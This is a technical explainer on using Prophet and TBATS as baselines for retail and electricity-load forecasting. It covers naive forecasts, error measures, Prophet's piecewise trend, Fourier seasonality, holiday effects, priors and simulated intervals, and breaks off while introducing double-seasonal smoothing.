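# Prophet and TBATS as Baselines for Business and Utility Forecasting

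## What a forecasting baseline is for, and the terms needed to follow one

Prophet and TBATS are two automatic methods for forecasting a time series, a sequence of measurements such as a shop's daily sales or a town's hourly electricity use. They estimate the trend and repeating patterns in a single series from its past values, then extend them into the future. Both are free software and handle several repeating patterns at once, which most older methods do not. Companies use them for routine forecasts, and researchers also use them as baselines. A baseline is a forecast from an established or simple method, which a newer method has to beat to justify the extra effort of using it.

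A retailer with daily sales figures needs forecasts to order stock and plan shifts. It runs out of stock if the forecast is too low and ties up money in unsold goods if it is too high. In *Low-hanging fruit*, a chapter of their textbook on demand forecasting, Kolassa, Rostami-Tabar and Siemsen (2023) describe a typical case in which customers buy more on Fridays and Saturdays than on other days, and more in summer than in winter. A useful forecast has to account for both patterns.

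An electric utility tracks its load, the power its customers draw, hour by hour. A forecast for tomorrow helps it decide which generators to run, and a forecast for the next five years helps it decide whether to build another power plant. *Forecasting* (Hyndman, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2026) lists the power plant decision alongside staffing a call centre next week and routing telecommunication traffic a few minutes ahead. Load varies with the time of day, the calendar and the weather. OTexts' *Complex seasonality*, a chapter of Hyndman and Athanasopoulos's forecasting textbook, plots half-hourly demand in the Australian state of Victoria against temperature. Demand rises on cold days because of heating and on hot days because of cooling.

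### Trend, seasonality and horizon

The trend is the slow movement of a series underneath its repeating patterns. Seasonality is any pattern that repeats with a known period, such as a day, a week or a year. Hourly load usually has daily, weekly and annual patterns, with periods of 24, 168 and about 8,766 observations. These numbers depend on the measurement interval. Another series in the OTexts chapter counts weekday calls to a North American bank in five-minute intervals, with a daily period of 169 observations and a weekly period of 845.

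Some periods are not whole numbers. A year averages 365.25/7, or about 52.18, weeks. A method that repeats the same 52 weekly values therefore drifts from the calendar by about 1.25 days a year. After five years the pattern is almost a week off, enough to put a Christmas peak in the wrong week.

A model does not need to include every calendar period. 180 days of data are too few to estimate an annual pattern, and there is no reason to expect a natural quantity such as temperature to follow the working week.

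The horizon is how many periods ahead a forecast reaches. Sean Taylor and Benjamin Letham, who developed Prophet at Facebook, report in their paper *Forecasting at Scale* (2017) that they typically forecast 30, 90, 180 or 365 days ahead. A utility that schedules generators may need only the next 24 or 48 hours. Errors usually grow with the horizon, so an accuracy figure is hard to interpret unless the horizon is given.

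A point forecast is a single number for each future period, such as 1,200 units on Friday. A prediction interval is a range with a stated chance of containing the outcome, such as an 80% chance that sales fall between 1,050 and 1,350. The retailer needs the range to set its safety stock, the extra goods it holds in case demand exceeds the forecast. One outcome cannot show whether an interval was accurate, because even a perfect 80% interval misses one time in five. *Error measures*, another chapter of the book by Kolassa and colleagues, gives an example with 100 intervals meant to have 95% coverage. If only 90 of them contain the outcome, a chi-squared test gives 5.26, above the critical value of 3.84 at the 5% level. The shortfall is then too large to attribute to chance, and the forecaster should recheck how the method computes its intervals.

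### The simplest forecasts, and why anyone bothers with them

The naive forecast repeats the last observed value over the whole horizon. It adapts at once to a change in level, but an unusual last value distorts the whole forecast. The historical mean averages all past values, so it hardly moves when a new one arrives. Neither is much use for a strongly seasonal series. The naive forecast lags behind the season, and the mean is too low in the busy months and too high in the quiet ones.

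The seasonal naive forecast repeats the value observed one season earlier. Next Wednesday's sales will equal last Wednesday's; next January's will equal last January's. If m is the seasonal period, T the date of the last observation and h the number of steps ahead, the forecast for the first season is

ŷ(T + h) = y(T + h − m), for h = 1, …, m,

and for later seasons it repeats the same m values. There is nothing to estimate.

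When a series has two seasonal patterns, the forecaster has to choose which to follow. Kolassa and colleagues suggest following the stronger one. A forecast for Wednesday would use last Wednesday's value if the days of the week differ more than the times of year, or the same week of the previous year if the annual swing is larger. The forecaster can also average the two or use a Wednesday from about the same time last year, but all of these options are rough compromises.

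Simple forecasts are worth computing because they are often hard to beat. Kolassa and colleagues cite a 2014 study of several businesses by Steve Morlidge, in which half of the companies' forecasts did not improve on the naive one. The companies had paid for software and analysts' time, but for those forecasts, copying the last figure would have worked at least as well. They could not have learned this from their forecasts' error figures alone. For example, a new method that forecasts load with an average error of 3% sounds accurate, but if the seasonal naive forecast is off by 3.2% on the same days, most of that accuracy comes from the regularity of the series.

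Baselines also help find a model's faults. Taylor and Letham recommend comparing any forecasting procedure with the last value, the sample mean and automatic methods. When a model's errors are large relative to the baselines' errors, they take this as a sign that the trend or seasonality may be misspecified, and an analyst examines the model.

A new method can have a lower error and still not be worth having. The *Error measures* chapter gives the example of two forecasts that differ in accuracy but lead to the same production plan because of logistical constraints, so they are equally good for the business.

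The seasonal naive forecast is limited as a baseline for the retailer and the utility because it follows only one seasonal pattern at a time. A new method may beat it on hourly load only because it accounts for both the hour and the day of the week, which a much simpler method could also do. A stricter test needs a baseline that handles several seasonal patterns. Prophet and TBATS can serve as that baseline, and both build on older techniques.

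### Exponential smoothing, ARIMA and Fourier terms

Exponential smoothing updates a forecast after each new error, so that older data count for less and less. In the version that the US standards institute sets out in NIST's *Forecasting with Single Exponential Smoothing*, the rule is

new forecast = old forecast + α × (actual value − old forecast),

where α, the smoothing parameter, lies between 0 and 1. Portland State University's *Exponential Smoothing Forecasting* works one update through. The forecast was 128, the actual value turned out to be 133, and α is 0.3. The error is 5, so the forecast rises by 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, to 129.5. Repeating the rule gives the latest observation a weight of 0.3, the one before it 0.21, the one before that 0.147, and so on down. A larger α makes the forecast react faster and also makes it follow more of the noise.

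This simplest version tracks only a level. Fuller versions, developed in the 1950s and 1960s, add a slope and a seasonal pattern, each with its own smoothing parameter. They suited the data of their time. As Kolassa and colleagues note in *Long, multiple and non-periodic seasonal cycles*, most series were then monthly or quarterly, with 12 or four seasonal values to update. An annual pattern in hourly data would need more than 8,000 seasonal values, each updated once a year.

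ARIMA, short for autoregressive integrated moving average, is the other classic family. An autoregressive model predicts a value from the values just before it. The simplest case is y(t) = a + b·y(t − 1) + noise. With a = 20 and b = 0.8, a value of 150 today gives a forecast of 20 + 0.8 × 150 = 140 for tomorrow and 132 for the day after, and later forecasts keep falling towards the long-run mean of 100. The moving-average part adds the effect of recent random shocks. The "integrated" part means that the model works on the differences between successive values, which removes a trend. To fit an ARIMA model, an analyst must choose three orders, which are the number of past values, rounds of differencing and past shocks. Software can choose them automatically, but Taylor and Letham complain that when the automatic choice goes wrong, a typical analyst does not know which order to change. An ARIMA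 model without differencing is called an ARMA model, which TBATS uses for its errors.

Fourier terms, or harmonics, offer a more compact way to describe a seasonal pattern. They are pairs of sine and cosine waves that fit a whole number of times into the period. Added together in the right proportions, they can approximate any smooth repeating shape:

s(t) = Σ [aₙ cos(2πnt/P) + bₙ sin(2πnt/P)], summed over n = 1, …, N.

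Here P is the period, N is the number of pairs, and the coefficients aₙ and bₙ are estimated from the data. The nth pair completes n waves per period, so a larger N allows sharper peaks but also makes it easier to fit noise. Taylor and Letham found that N = 10 works well for most yearly patterns, which takes 20 coefficients instead of 365 daily values. For weekly patterns they use N = 3, or six coefficients. With daily data, those six coefficients and an overall level can reproduce any seven values exactly. P can be fractional, such as 365.25 or 52.18, because a sine wave has a value at every point in time. Both Prophet and TBATS use Fourier terms, but only TBATS lets the seasonal pattern change over time.

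### Measuring the error

To test a method, a forecaster fits it to the earlier part of a series, the training data, and compares its forecasts with the later part, the test data. The error e is the difference between the forecast and the actual value y in one test period, and n is the number of test periods. Four measures each combine the n errors into a single number.

- Mean absolute error: MAE = (1/n) Σ |e|
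- Root mean squared error: RMSE = √[(1/n) Σ e²]
- Mean absolute percentage error: MAPE = (100/n) Σ |e| / y, for positive y
- Mean absolute scaled error: MASE = MAE on the test data / MAE of a naive forecast on the training data

Take four days of sales as a small example.

| Day | Actual | Forecast | Absolute error | Squared error | Percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 100 | 104 | 4 | 16 | 4.0% |
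| Tuesday | 80 | 88 | 8 | 64 | 10.0% |
| Wednesday | 160 | 156 | 4 | 16 | 2.5% |
| Thursday | 200 | 184 | 16 | 256 | 8.0% |
| Mean | | | 8 | 88 | 6.1% |

The MAE is 8 units. The RMSE is the square root of 88, about 9.4, and it exceeds the MAE because squaring gives Thursday's large miss more weight. Both are in units of sales, so they are unsuitable for comparing a product that sells 30 a day with one that sells 2,000. The MAPE of 6.1% has no units, but it divides each error by the actual value, so it is undefined on a day with no sales and very large on a day with almost none. It also gives Tuesday's error of 8 more weight than Thursday's error of 16 because Tuesday was a quiet day.

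Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed the MASE to avoid these problems. For seasonal data, the denominator is usually the mean absolute error of the seasonal naive forecast on the training data. If daily sales in the training data differed from sales a week earlier by 10 units on average, a forecast with a mean absolute error of 8 units has a MASE of 8/10 = 0.8.

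The denominator of MASE comes from the training data, so a score of 0.8 does not mean that the method was 20% better than the seasonal naive forecast on the test data. If the four test days happened to be unusually regular, the seasonal naive forecast might have had an error of only 7 on them, giving it a MASE of 0.7, which is better than 0.8. A method can also score above 1 and still beat the seasonal naive forecast. *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard* (Islam and Mohammed, 2026) compared 25 methods on monthly spending by the business customers of an online marketplace. The seasonal naive forecast had a mean MASE of 1.235, so a method with a score of 1.1 would have beaten it. Scores above 1 are also common when the denominator is a one-step naive forecast and the method forecasts several steps ahead. The *Error measures* chapter gives values of 1.38 for monthly, 1.43 for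 quarterly and 2.28 for yearly data from competitive methods. It is therefore safer to report the baseline's MASE next to the new method's.

### How neural forecasters differ

Prophet and TBATS are local models, meaning they fit each series separately. Most neural forecasters are global, meaning one network trains on many series together, such as the sales of every product in a retail chain. Forecasts for a product with a short history can then benefit from patterns in the other series. Training consists of running the network on stretches of past data, comparing its output with what followed, and adjusting its internal weights to reduce the error.

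Some neural networks train on past values of the series they will forecast. DeepAR works through a series step by step and produces a probability distribution for each next value. N-HiTS adds up several partial forecasts, with coarse ones for slow movements and finer ones for fast movements. Islam and Mohammed trained both on data from their marketplace customers, and retrained them at every forecast date to keep later data out of training.

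Users of time-series foundation models can skip this work. Developers pretrain the models on large collections of series from fields such as weather, energy, retail and transport (*Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models*, 2026). The user supplies the history of a new series and gets a forecast immediately. Current examples are Amazon's Chronos-2, Google's TimesFM 2.5 and Salesforce's Moirai 2.0. They are small compared with language models. Chronos-2 has 120 million parameters and Moirai 2.0 has 36 million (*Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning*, 2026), while TimesFM 2.5 has 200 million (*Decouple to Reuse*, 2026). Chronos-2 can also use related series and outside variables, such as temperature in the utility's case.

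Local methods used to be clearly more convenient than neural networks, which needed many series and someone to train them. Foundation models need neither, so using a local method as a baseline now needs a justification other than convenience.

### Where the two methods came from

Alysha De Livera and Rob Hyndman of Monash University in Australia described TBATS in a 2009 working paper, *Forecasting time series with complex seasonal patterns using exponential smoothing*, which they revised in 2010. The journal version, with Ralph Snyder as third author, appeared in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* in 2011. They wanted to extend exponential smoothing to series it could not handle, including those with several seasonal periods, very long periods or non-integer ones. The name stands for trigonometric (Fourier) terms, a Box-Cox transformation to even out the size of fluctuations,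 ARMA errors, a trend and seasonal components. Most users know it as the function `tbats()` in Hyndman's forecast package for the statistical language R, for which Razbash and Hyndman wrote the documentation.

Facebook released Prophet for Python and R on 23 February 2017. In the announcement, *Prophet* (2017), Taylor and Letham explain that Facebook needed many forecasts for capacity planning and goal setting, but that analysts who could produce good ones were rare. They wanted a tool that someone without training in time series could adjust. They intended it for hourly, daily or weekly data with at least a few months of history, strong weekly and yearly patterns, known holidays, some missing values and occasional changes of trend. At Facebook, Prophet often replaced the R forecast package, because they thought even experienced analysts were unlikely to choose the right method and settings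 from the many that the package offers.

TBATS was one of those methods, and Taylor and Letham used it as a baseline for Prophet. Their test series was the number of events that users created on Facebook each day. They ran TBATS with weekly and yearly seasonality, along with automatic ARIMA, automatic exponential smoothing and the seasonal naive forecast. Prophet had the lowest MAPE at every horizon. But this was a single series from the company whose data had shaped Prophet's design, so the result is weak evidence of how Prophet and TBATS compare on a utility's load or another firm's sales.

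## How Prophet computes a forecast

The Facebook events series had the features that Taylor and Letham considered typical of business data. It had a weekly and a yearly cycle, a dip around Christmas and New Year, a change of trend in its last six months and some outliers. Prophet describes such a series as a sum, with one term for each kind of regular movement:

y(t) = g(t) + s(t) + h(t) + ε(t).

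Here g(t) is the trend, s(t) the seasonality, h(t) the effect of holidays and other listed events, and ε(t) the remaining error. Prophet estimates the first three terms from past data, then forecasts a future date by adding their values for that date. Statisticians call this a generalized additive model, a regression that adds separate, possibly curved functions of its inputs. In Prophet's basic version, the only input is the date.

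Taylor and Letham describe the method as "a curve-fitting exercise" and contrast it with models such as ARIMA, which account for the dependence between successive values by predicting each value from earlier ones. Prophet uses past values only to fit a curve over time, and its forecast for a future date is the value of the curve at that date.

Suppose that sales have been 20 units above the fitted curve every day for the past week. A model with autoregressive errors and a coefficient of 0.8 would add 16 units to tomorrow's forecast and 12.8 to the next day's, but Prophet would add nothing. If the analyst refits Prophet, the seven high values get no more weight than any other seven. This is a handicap for a utility forecasting tomorrow's load, because the cold spell that raised demand today will probably last until tomorrow. It matters little 180 days ahead, when the autoregressive correction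 would be close to zero.

Prophet does not need evenly spaced observations or filled-in missing values. The software drops the dates without a value and fits the curve to the rest. An analyst can also plot the trend, the weekly pattern and the yearly pattern separately to see which one looks wrong. In a draft from January 2017, Taylor and Letham wrote that they could give the errors an ARIMA-type structure with minimal changes when a series is evenly spaced. They removed the remark from later versions, and the package still treats the errors as independent.

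### A trend made of straight segments

A straight-line trend has a slope k and an offset m, which is its value on day zero. (In the seasonal naive formula, m stood for the seasonal period.) Prophet lets the slope change at certain dates t₁, t₂ and so on, the changepoints. At changepoint j the slope changes by δⱼ. Changing the slope alone would make the line jump, because the formula multiplies the slope by all the time since day zero. Each changepoint therefore also brings a correction γⱼ to the offset:

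g(t) = (k + Σ δⱼ) t + (m + Σ γⱼ), where γⱼ = −tⱼδⱼ.

Both sums run over the changepoints up to time t.

For example, a shop's sales trend might start at 100 units a day and rise by 2 units each day until day 50, when the slope changes by −1.5 to 0.5. Prophet adds a correction of −50 × (−1.5) = 75 to the offset, which becomes 175. The old and new lines then meet on day 50, since 2 × 50 + 100 and 0.5 × 50 + 175 both equal 200. On day 60 the trend is 0.5 × 60 + 175 = 205. Without the correction it would be 130, because the trend would have dropped by more than a third on day 50.

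Suppose day 60 is a Friday, which usually adds 18 units, and a local holiday, which adds 40. The model's value for the day is 205 + 18 + 40 = 263.

These effects stay the same size in units as the shop grows. If the actual effects grow with sales, the analyst can make them multiplicative. Prophet then adds the percentages before applying them to the trend, so a Friday effect of 10% and a holiday effect of 20% give 205 × (1 + 0.10 + 0.20) = 266.5. Taylor and Letham suggest fitting the additive model to the logarithm of the series instead. The percentages then multiply each other, giving 205 × 1.10 × 1.20 = 270.6.

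In the trend formula, changepoint j contributes δⱼt − tⱼδⱼ, which simplifies to δⱼ(t − tⱼ), the change in slope times the number of days since the changepoint. Once the changepoint dates are fixed, the trend is an ordinary linear regression in which only the sizes of the changes are unknown.

An analyst who knows when a product launched can enter that date as a changepoint. Otherwise Prophet picks candidate dates, by default 25 spread evenly over the first 80% of the history, and estimates a slope change at each. The priors described below are meant to keep most of these changes close to zero. The slope stays constant after the last changepoint, so the forecast extends the final segment as a straight line. For the shop, the trend on day 110 is 0.5 × 110 + 175 = 230.

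### A trend with a ceiling

A straight line is a poor description of growth that must level off. The number of Facebook users in a region cannot exceed the number of people there with internet access. For such cases, Taylor and Letham use the logistic curve from population biology:

g(t) = C / (1 + exp(−k(t − m))).

C is the capacity, the ceiling that the curve approaches. k is now a growth rate, and m is the time when the curve reaches half the capacity. With a capacity of 1,000 customers, a rate of 0.05 per day and m = 100, the trend is 500 on day 100 and 881 on day 140.

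The growth rate can change at changepoints here too, but the correction takes a different form. To keep the curve continuous, the product of rate and time since the midpoint, k(t − m), must be the same just before and just after the change. Solving for the new offset gives the correction

γⱼ = (tⱼ − m_old)(1 − k_old / k_new).

If the rate halves to 0.025 on day 140, the correction is (140 − 100)(1 − 2) = −40 and the new offset is 60. The rate times the days since the offset was 0.05 × 40 = 2 and is now 0.025 × 80 = 2, so the curve still passes through 881. By day 180 it reaches 953, instead of 982 at the old rate.

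The analyst has to supply the capacity for every date, past and future, because Prophet does not estimate it. The capacity may rise or fall over time. Taylor and Letham suggest using known market sizes or outside figures such as World Bank population forecasts. A long forecast with steady positive growth ends up near the capacity, so if the capacity is set 20% too high, the forecast will eventually be about 20% too high. The analyst can also set a floor above zero, which the software subtracts before fitting and adds back afterwards. The package also has a third option, a flat trend.

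### Seasonality from sine and cosine waves

The seasonal term uses the Fourier series introduced earlier, one for each period. For each date, the software computes the values of the sine and cosine waves and multiplies them by coefficients:

s(t) = X(t)β,

where X(t) is the row of wave values for that date and β the list of coefficients. The values in X(t) depend only on the calendar, so the software can compute them for any future date. With ten pairs of waves for the year and three for the week, daily data need 26 coefficients in all. Hourly data also need a daily pattern, for which Facebook's *R/prophet.R*, the main source file of the R package, uses four pairs. That brings the total to 34.

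The waves average to zero over a full period, so the trend sets the overall level. With daily data, the seven weekday effects therefore add up to zero. Since the Friday effect is +18, the other six must add up to −18.

The small number of coefficients limits the shapes the model can fit. The shortest of the ten yearly waves lasts 36.5 days, so the yearly pattern can easily fit a summer peak that builds over two months, but it will spread a four-day dip over the surrounding weeks.

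A similar restriction affects hourly load. The daily pattern is the same every day, and the weekly pattern adds a slow wave with at most three peaks a week. The weekly pattern can lower the load throughout Sunday, but it cannot remove Sunday's morning peak, because that would require a different daily shape at weekends. An analyst can allow for this by defining separate daily patterns for working days and weekends. The coefficients also stay the same for the whole series, so the model weights the first and last years equally and forecasts roughly the average pattern across all years.

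### Holidays and events

Some events are too short for the yearly waves, and some move around the calendar. Thanksgiving in the United States fell on 26 November in 2015 and on 24 November in 2016. Many countries have holidays that follow the lunar calendar. Prophet asks the analyst for a list of such events with their past and future dates, and gives each event its own effect κ:

h(t) = Σ κᵢ × 1(t is a date of event i).

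The indicator 1(…) equals 1 on the dates of the event and 0 on all others. A holiday often affects the days around it, so the analyst can define a window in which each day has its own indicator and effect. For example, a window from one day before Christmas to one day after takes three parameters, and the effect can be positive on Christmas Eve and negative on Christmas Day.

Facebook's *Modeling Holidays*, a page of the Prophet documentation, shows how Prophet adds the effects of overlapping events. The series is the logarithm of daily views of the Wikipedia article on Peyton Manning, an American football player. The event list has 14 playoff games, three of which are also listed as Super Bowls. The fitted playoff effect is 1.22 on the day of the game and 1.90 on the day after. A Super Bowl adds another 1.20 and 1.44, for totals of 2.43 and 3.35.

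The future dates have to be in the list too. If the analyst enters only past dates, the model estimates the effect and then leaves it out of the forecast.

An additive holiday effect is the same every year, whatever the weekday. Suppose a shop closes on Christmas Day, and the trend and weekday effects alone would give a forecast of 220 units on a Friday and 150 on a Sunday. To bring the forecast to zero, the holiday effect would have to be −220 on the Friday and −150 on the Sunday. If the history contains one Friday Christmas and one Sunday Christmas, the model estimates a single effect of about −185, so it predicts sales of about 35 units for a Friday Christmas and −35 for a Sunday one.

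### Priors and the quantity Prophet minimises

A model with 25 possible slope changes and dozens of seasonal and holiday effects would fit a good deal of noise if it only minimised its errors. Taylor and Letham prevent this with priors. A prior is a probability distribution that describes which values of a parameter are plausible before seeing the data. Updating the priors with the data gives the posterior distribution. By default, Prophet uses the most probable set of parameter values under the posterior, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate.

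The code listing in Taylor and Letham's paper uses the name sigma both for the scale of the seasonal prior and, in the linear version, for the size of the noise. They are different quantities. Facebook's *prophet.stan*, the model file that the package runs, has a separate name for each. In what follows, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and νᵢ is the prior scale of coefficient i, where the coefficients βᵢ now include the holiday effects. With the default number of changepoints, a daily series with weekly and yearly seasonality has these parameters:

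| Parameters | Number | Prior |
|---|---|---|
| Initial slope k and offset m | 2 | Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 5 |
| Slope changes δⱼ | 25 | Laplace, mean 0, scale τ |
| Seasonal coefficients βᵢ | 26 | Normal, mean 0, standard deviation νᵢ |
| Noise σ | 1 | Normal, scale 0.5, positive values only |
| Total without holidays | 54 | |

Each holiday adds one coefficient for every day in its window, also with a normal prior.

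The Laplace distribution has a sharp peak at zero and long tails. Its density is proportional to exp(−|δ|/τ), while the density of a normal prior is proportional to exp(−β²/(2ν²)). To find the most probable parameters, the software multiplies the densities of all the priors by the probability of the data. Maximising that product is the same as minimising its negative logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

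By default, Prophet fits its parameters by minimizing J = Σ [y(t) − ŷ(t)]² / (2σ²) + n log σ + Σ |δⱼ| / τ + Σ βᵢ² / (2νᵢ²) + (k² + m²)/50 + 2σ², where y(t) is the scaled observation, ŷ(t) is the fitted value, n is the number of observations and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The first two terms come from the likelihood and measure how well the model fits the data. The remaining terms come from the priors and penalize large values of the changes in trend slope δⱼ, the seasonal, holiday and regressor coefficients βᵢ, the initial slope k, the trend offset m, and σ. Smaller values of τ and νᵢ strengthen the penalties on δⱼ and βᵢ.

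Here ŷ(t) is the fitted value and n the number of observations. The first two terms come from the normal errors and the others from the priors. The terms for k, m and σ are weak in practice. With the noise level held fixed, multiplying the rest by 2σ² gives

Σ [y(t) − ŷ(t)]² + (2σ²/τ) Σ |δⱼ| + Σ (σ²/νᵢ²) βᵢ².

This is ordinary least squares with a lasso penalty on the absolute sizes of the slope changes and a ridge penalty on the squares of the seasonal and holiday effects.

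The ridge and lasso penalties differ most near zero. The ridge penalty on a small coefficient is already almost zero, so shrinking the coefficient further barely reduces the penalty. The lasso penalty grows by the same amount for each unit of slope change, however small the change is. The best slope change at a candidate changepoint is therefore exactly zero unless a nonzero value would reduce the squared error by more than it adds to the penalty. This lets Prophet start with many candidate dates and use only a few. The penalty does not apply to the initial slope k, so as τ approaches zero, all the slope changes vanish and the trend becomes one straight line or one logistic curve.

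Taylor and Letham wrote the model in Stan, a programming language for Bayesian statistics, and minimized J with its L-BFGS routine. L-BFGS chooses each change to the parameters using the direction in which J falls fastest and an estimate of J's curvature from the last few steps. The search starts from a straight line through the first and last observations, with all slope changes and seasonal effects at zero. According to Prophet's *R/stan_backends.R*, the R package switches to Newton's method, which computes the curvature directly, when there are fewer than 100 observations or when L-BFGS fails. L-BFGS assumes a smooth function, but the lasso penalty has a corner at zero, so unused changepoints usually end up with tiny slope changes instead of exact zeros.

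For a linear trend with additive effects and a fixed noise level, J has a single minimum, so the starting point should not affect the result. This is not guaranteed for logistic trends or multiplicative effects.

### How strongly the penalties act

The priors apply to a rescaled series. Before fitting, Prophet divides all values by the largest absolute value and rescales time so that the history runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the shop's history runs from day 0 to day 100 and its best day brought 300 sales. The slope change of −1.5 units per day becomes −1.5 × 100/300 = −0.5. With the default τ of 0.05, this change adds 0.5/0.05 = 10 to J.

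Whether the fit includes the change despite that penalty depends on the noise. Suppose the noise is 15 units, or 0.05 after rescaling, and day 50 is the only candidate changepoint. The best straight line through the whole history misses the bend, which adds about 12,000 to its total squared error. Dividing by 2 × 15² gives about 27, well above the penalty of 10, so the fit includes the changepoint. However, J is lowest at a slope change of about −1.2 rather than the full −1.5, because the last bit of change would add more to the penalty than it would take off the error term. The fitted trend therefore rises somewhat faster than the true one after day 50, and the forecast continues at that slope.

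A larger τ would reduce this bias but let more noise into the trend. A longer history also helps, because the squared errors accumulate with every observation while the penalty is counted only once. If the data included an extreme outlier, such as a faulty record of 3,000 sales, rescaling would shrink the slope change to −0.05 and its penalty to 1. The trend could then bend more easily everywhere, unless the outlier also raised the estimated noise.

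The ridge penalty is far weaker at its default scale of 10. The Friday effect of 18 units is 0.06 after rescaling. If a single coefficient had that value, it would add 0.06²/(2 × 10²), or 0.000018, to J. For a holiday that appears n times in the history, with the rest of the model held fixed, the penalty multiplies the unpenalised effect by

n / (n + σ²/ν²).

With σ = 0.05 and ν = 10, this factor is practically 1 even for a holiday that appears once, so the model attributes everything unusual about that day, including noise, to the holiday. If the analyst reduces ν to 0.05, the factor is 1/2 for a holiday seen once and 4/5 for one seen four times, so the model shrinks an effect more when there is less evidence for it.

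The same arithmetic casts doubt on an example in the documentation. Facebook refits the Peyton Manning series with a holiday prior scale of 1 instead of 10 and reports smaller holiday effects, especially for the Super Bowls. The Super Bowl effect on game day falls from 1.20 to 0.69, but the playoff effect rises from 1.22 to 1.36. The series peaks at just under 13, so an effect of 1.20 is about 0.09 after rescaling. Even with the tighter prior, this adds only 0.004 to J, which is too little to cut the effect almost in half. The two runs may have stopped at different points in the search. The scale probably has to be well below 1 for the holiday prior to make a difference.

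J assumes independent errors, which also affects the balance between fit and penalties. If a heatwave keeps load above the curve for ten days, those ten errors share one cause, but J counts them as ten separate pieces of evidence. The penalties are then too weak, and the trend may bend to follow the heatwave.

### Prediction intervals from simulated trends

The point forecast keeps the last slope forever. Real trends will change again, and Taylor and Letham estimate how much this matters by simulation. They assume that slope changes will be as frequent and as large in the future as they were in the history. With S changepoints over a history of T observations, each future date has a probability S/T of a new slope change. The sizes come from a Laplace distribution whose scale is the average absolute change in the fitted model:

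λ = (1/S) Σ |δⱼ|.

The R package uses a nearly equivalent procedure. It draws the number of new changes from a Poisson distribution, which describes how many events happen when they arrive randomly at a constant rate. It then places each change at a random time in the forecast period, with all times equally likely.

To produce an interval, the software repeats the following steps, by default 1,000 times.

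1. Draw the dates and sizes of the new slope changes.
2. Compute the trend with these changes included.
3. Add the seasonal and holiday effects, which are the same every time.
4. Add independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to each date.

For an 80% interval, the limits on each date are the values that cut off the lowest and highest 10% of the simulated outcomes.

Suppose that the shop's model had 25 candidates and found one slope change of −1.5, with the other 24 at zero. Then λ = 1.5/25 = 0.06 units per day. A forecast for the next 20 days contains five new changes on average. A change with u days left to run shifts the final value by δ × u, and summing over random dates gives the trend a variance of

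(changes per day) × 2λ² × H³/3

at horizon H. After 20 days the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 2 × 0.06² × 20³/3), or about 2.2 units. That is small compared with the noise of 15 units, and the 80% interval is roughly ±19. After 100 days the trend's standard deviation is about 24 units, and the interval is roughly ±37. Facebook's *Uncertainty Intervals* calls future trend changes the biggest source of uncertainty in the forecast. In this example they overtake the noise only after about 72 days.

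Taylor and Letham do not expect these intervals to have exact coverage, because they consider it a strong assumption that the trend will keep changing as it has in the past. The documentation describes this assumption as "probably not true". For example, a company that grew steadily for three years may soon face its first serious competitor, and the fitted slope changes would not reflect that.

Even when the assumption holds, the simulation makes a very large miss look much less likely than it is, because S includes all the candidate changepoints, even the unused ones. The shop's history had one sharp bend in 100 days, while a simulated future of the same length has about 25 slight ones. The total amount of change is the same on average, but many small changes in random directions largely cancel out. If bends of 1.5 units per day, up or down, occur once every 100 days on average, the trend's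 standard deviation after 100 days is about 87 units, compared with about 24 in the simulation.

Taylor and Letham recommend watching for widening intervals as a sign of overfitting, where the trend follows noise. If the analyst raises τ until the model uses all 25 changepoints, with an average change of 0.5 units per day, the errors on the history will shrink. But λ will rise to 0.5, and the trend's standard deviation after 100 days will grow to about 204 units.

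Prophet simulates each day's noise independently, which matters to a retailer who orders stock for a whole week. If the noise has a standard deviation of 15 units a day, independent errors give the weekly total a standard deviation of 15 × √7, or about 40 units. If each day's error actually has a correlation of 0.8 with the previous day's, the weekly standard deviation is about 84 units. The intervals for single days could then have the right coverage, but the weekly interval computed from the same simulations would be less than half as wide as it should be.

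By default, the simulation also treats the estimated seasonal and holiday effects as exact. To include their uncertainty, an analyst can replace the MAP estimate with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws many plausible parameter sets from the posterior distribution. The simulation then uses a different set for each group of draws. According to Facebook's documentation, fitting takes several minutes this way instead of several seconds. The trend intervals also tend to widen, because the slope changes at unused candidate changepoints now scatter around zero and raise λ. The simulation still assumes that the noise is independent and that the trend changes at its historical rate.

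## How TBATS computes a forecast

TBATS works through the history one observation at a time, whereas Prophet fits one curve to the whole history. TBATS forecasts each observation from its current estimates of the level, slope and seasonal patterns, then corrects each estimate by a fraction of the error. Forecasts of the future start from the estimates it has after the last correction.

TBATS is exponential smoothing with several additions, which De Livera, Hyndman and Snyder chose to fix the defects of an older smoothing method for electricity load.

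### Double-seasonal smoothing and its defects

Holt-Winters smoothing is the version with a level, a slope and one seasonal pattern. J. W. Taylor, who is not the Taylor behind Prophet, added a second pattern for electricity demand in *Short-Term Electricity Demand Forecasting Using Double Seasonal Exponential Smoothing* (2003). For hourly load, an additive version of the method is

y(t) = ℓ(t − 1) + b(t − 1) + s₁(t − 24) + s₂(t − 168) + e(t).

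Here ℓ is the level, b the slope, s₁ the effect of the hour of the day and s₂ the effect of the hour of the week. The error e(t) is whatever the other four terms miss. After each hour, the method updates all four:

ℓ(t) = ℓ(t − 1) + b(t − 1) + αe(t)

b(t) = b(t − 1) + βe(t)

s₁(t) = s₁(t − 24) + γ₁e(t)

s₂(t) = s₂(t − 168) + γ₂e(t)

Suppose a town's electricity load has a level of 1,000 megawatts and no slope. The daily pattern adds 120 for the hour from 6 pm, and the weekly pattern subtracts 30 on Sundays, so the forecast for Sunday at 6 pm is 1,090. The actual load is 1,110, an error of 20. With α = 0.1, γ₁ = 0.2 and γ₂ = 0.1, the level rises to 1,002, the 6 pm effect to 124 and the Sunday correction to −28. With β = 0.01, the slope becomes 0.2 megawatts an hour.

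J. W. Taylor used a new method to forecast demand from half an hour to a day ahead. The method beat both ordinary Holt-Winters and a well-specified ARIMA model with two seasonal patterns, but it had three defects.

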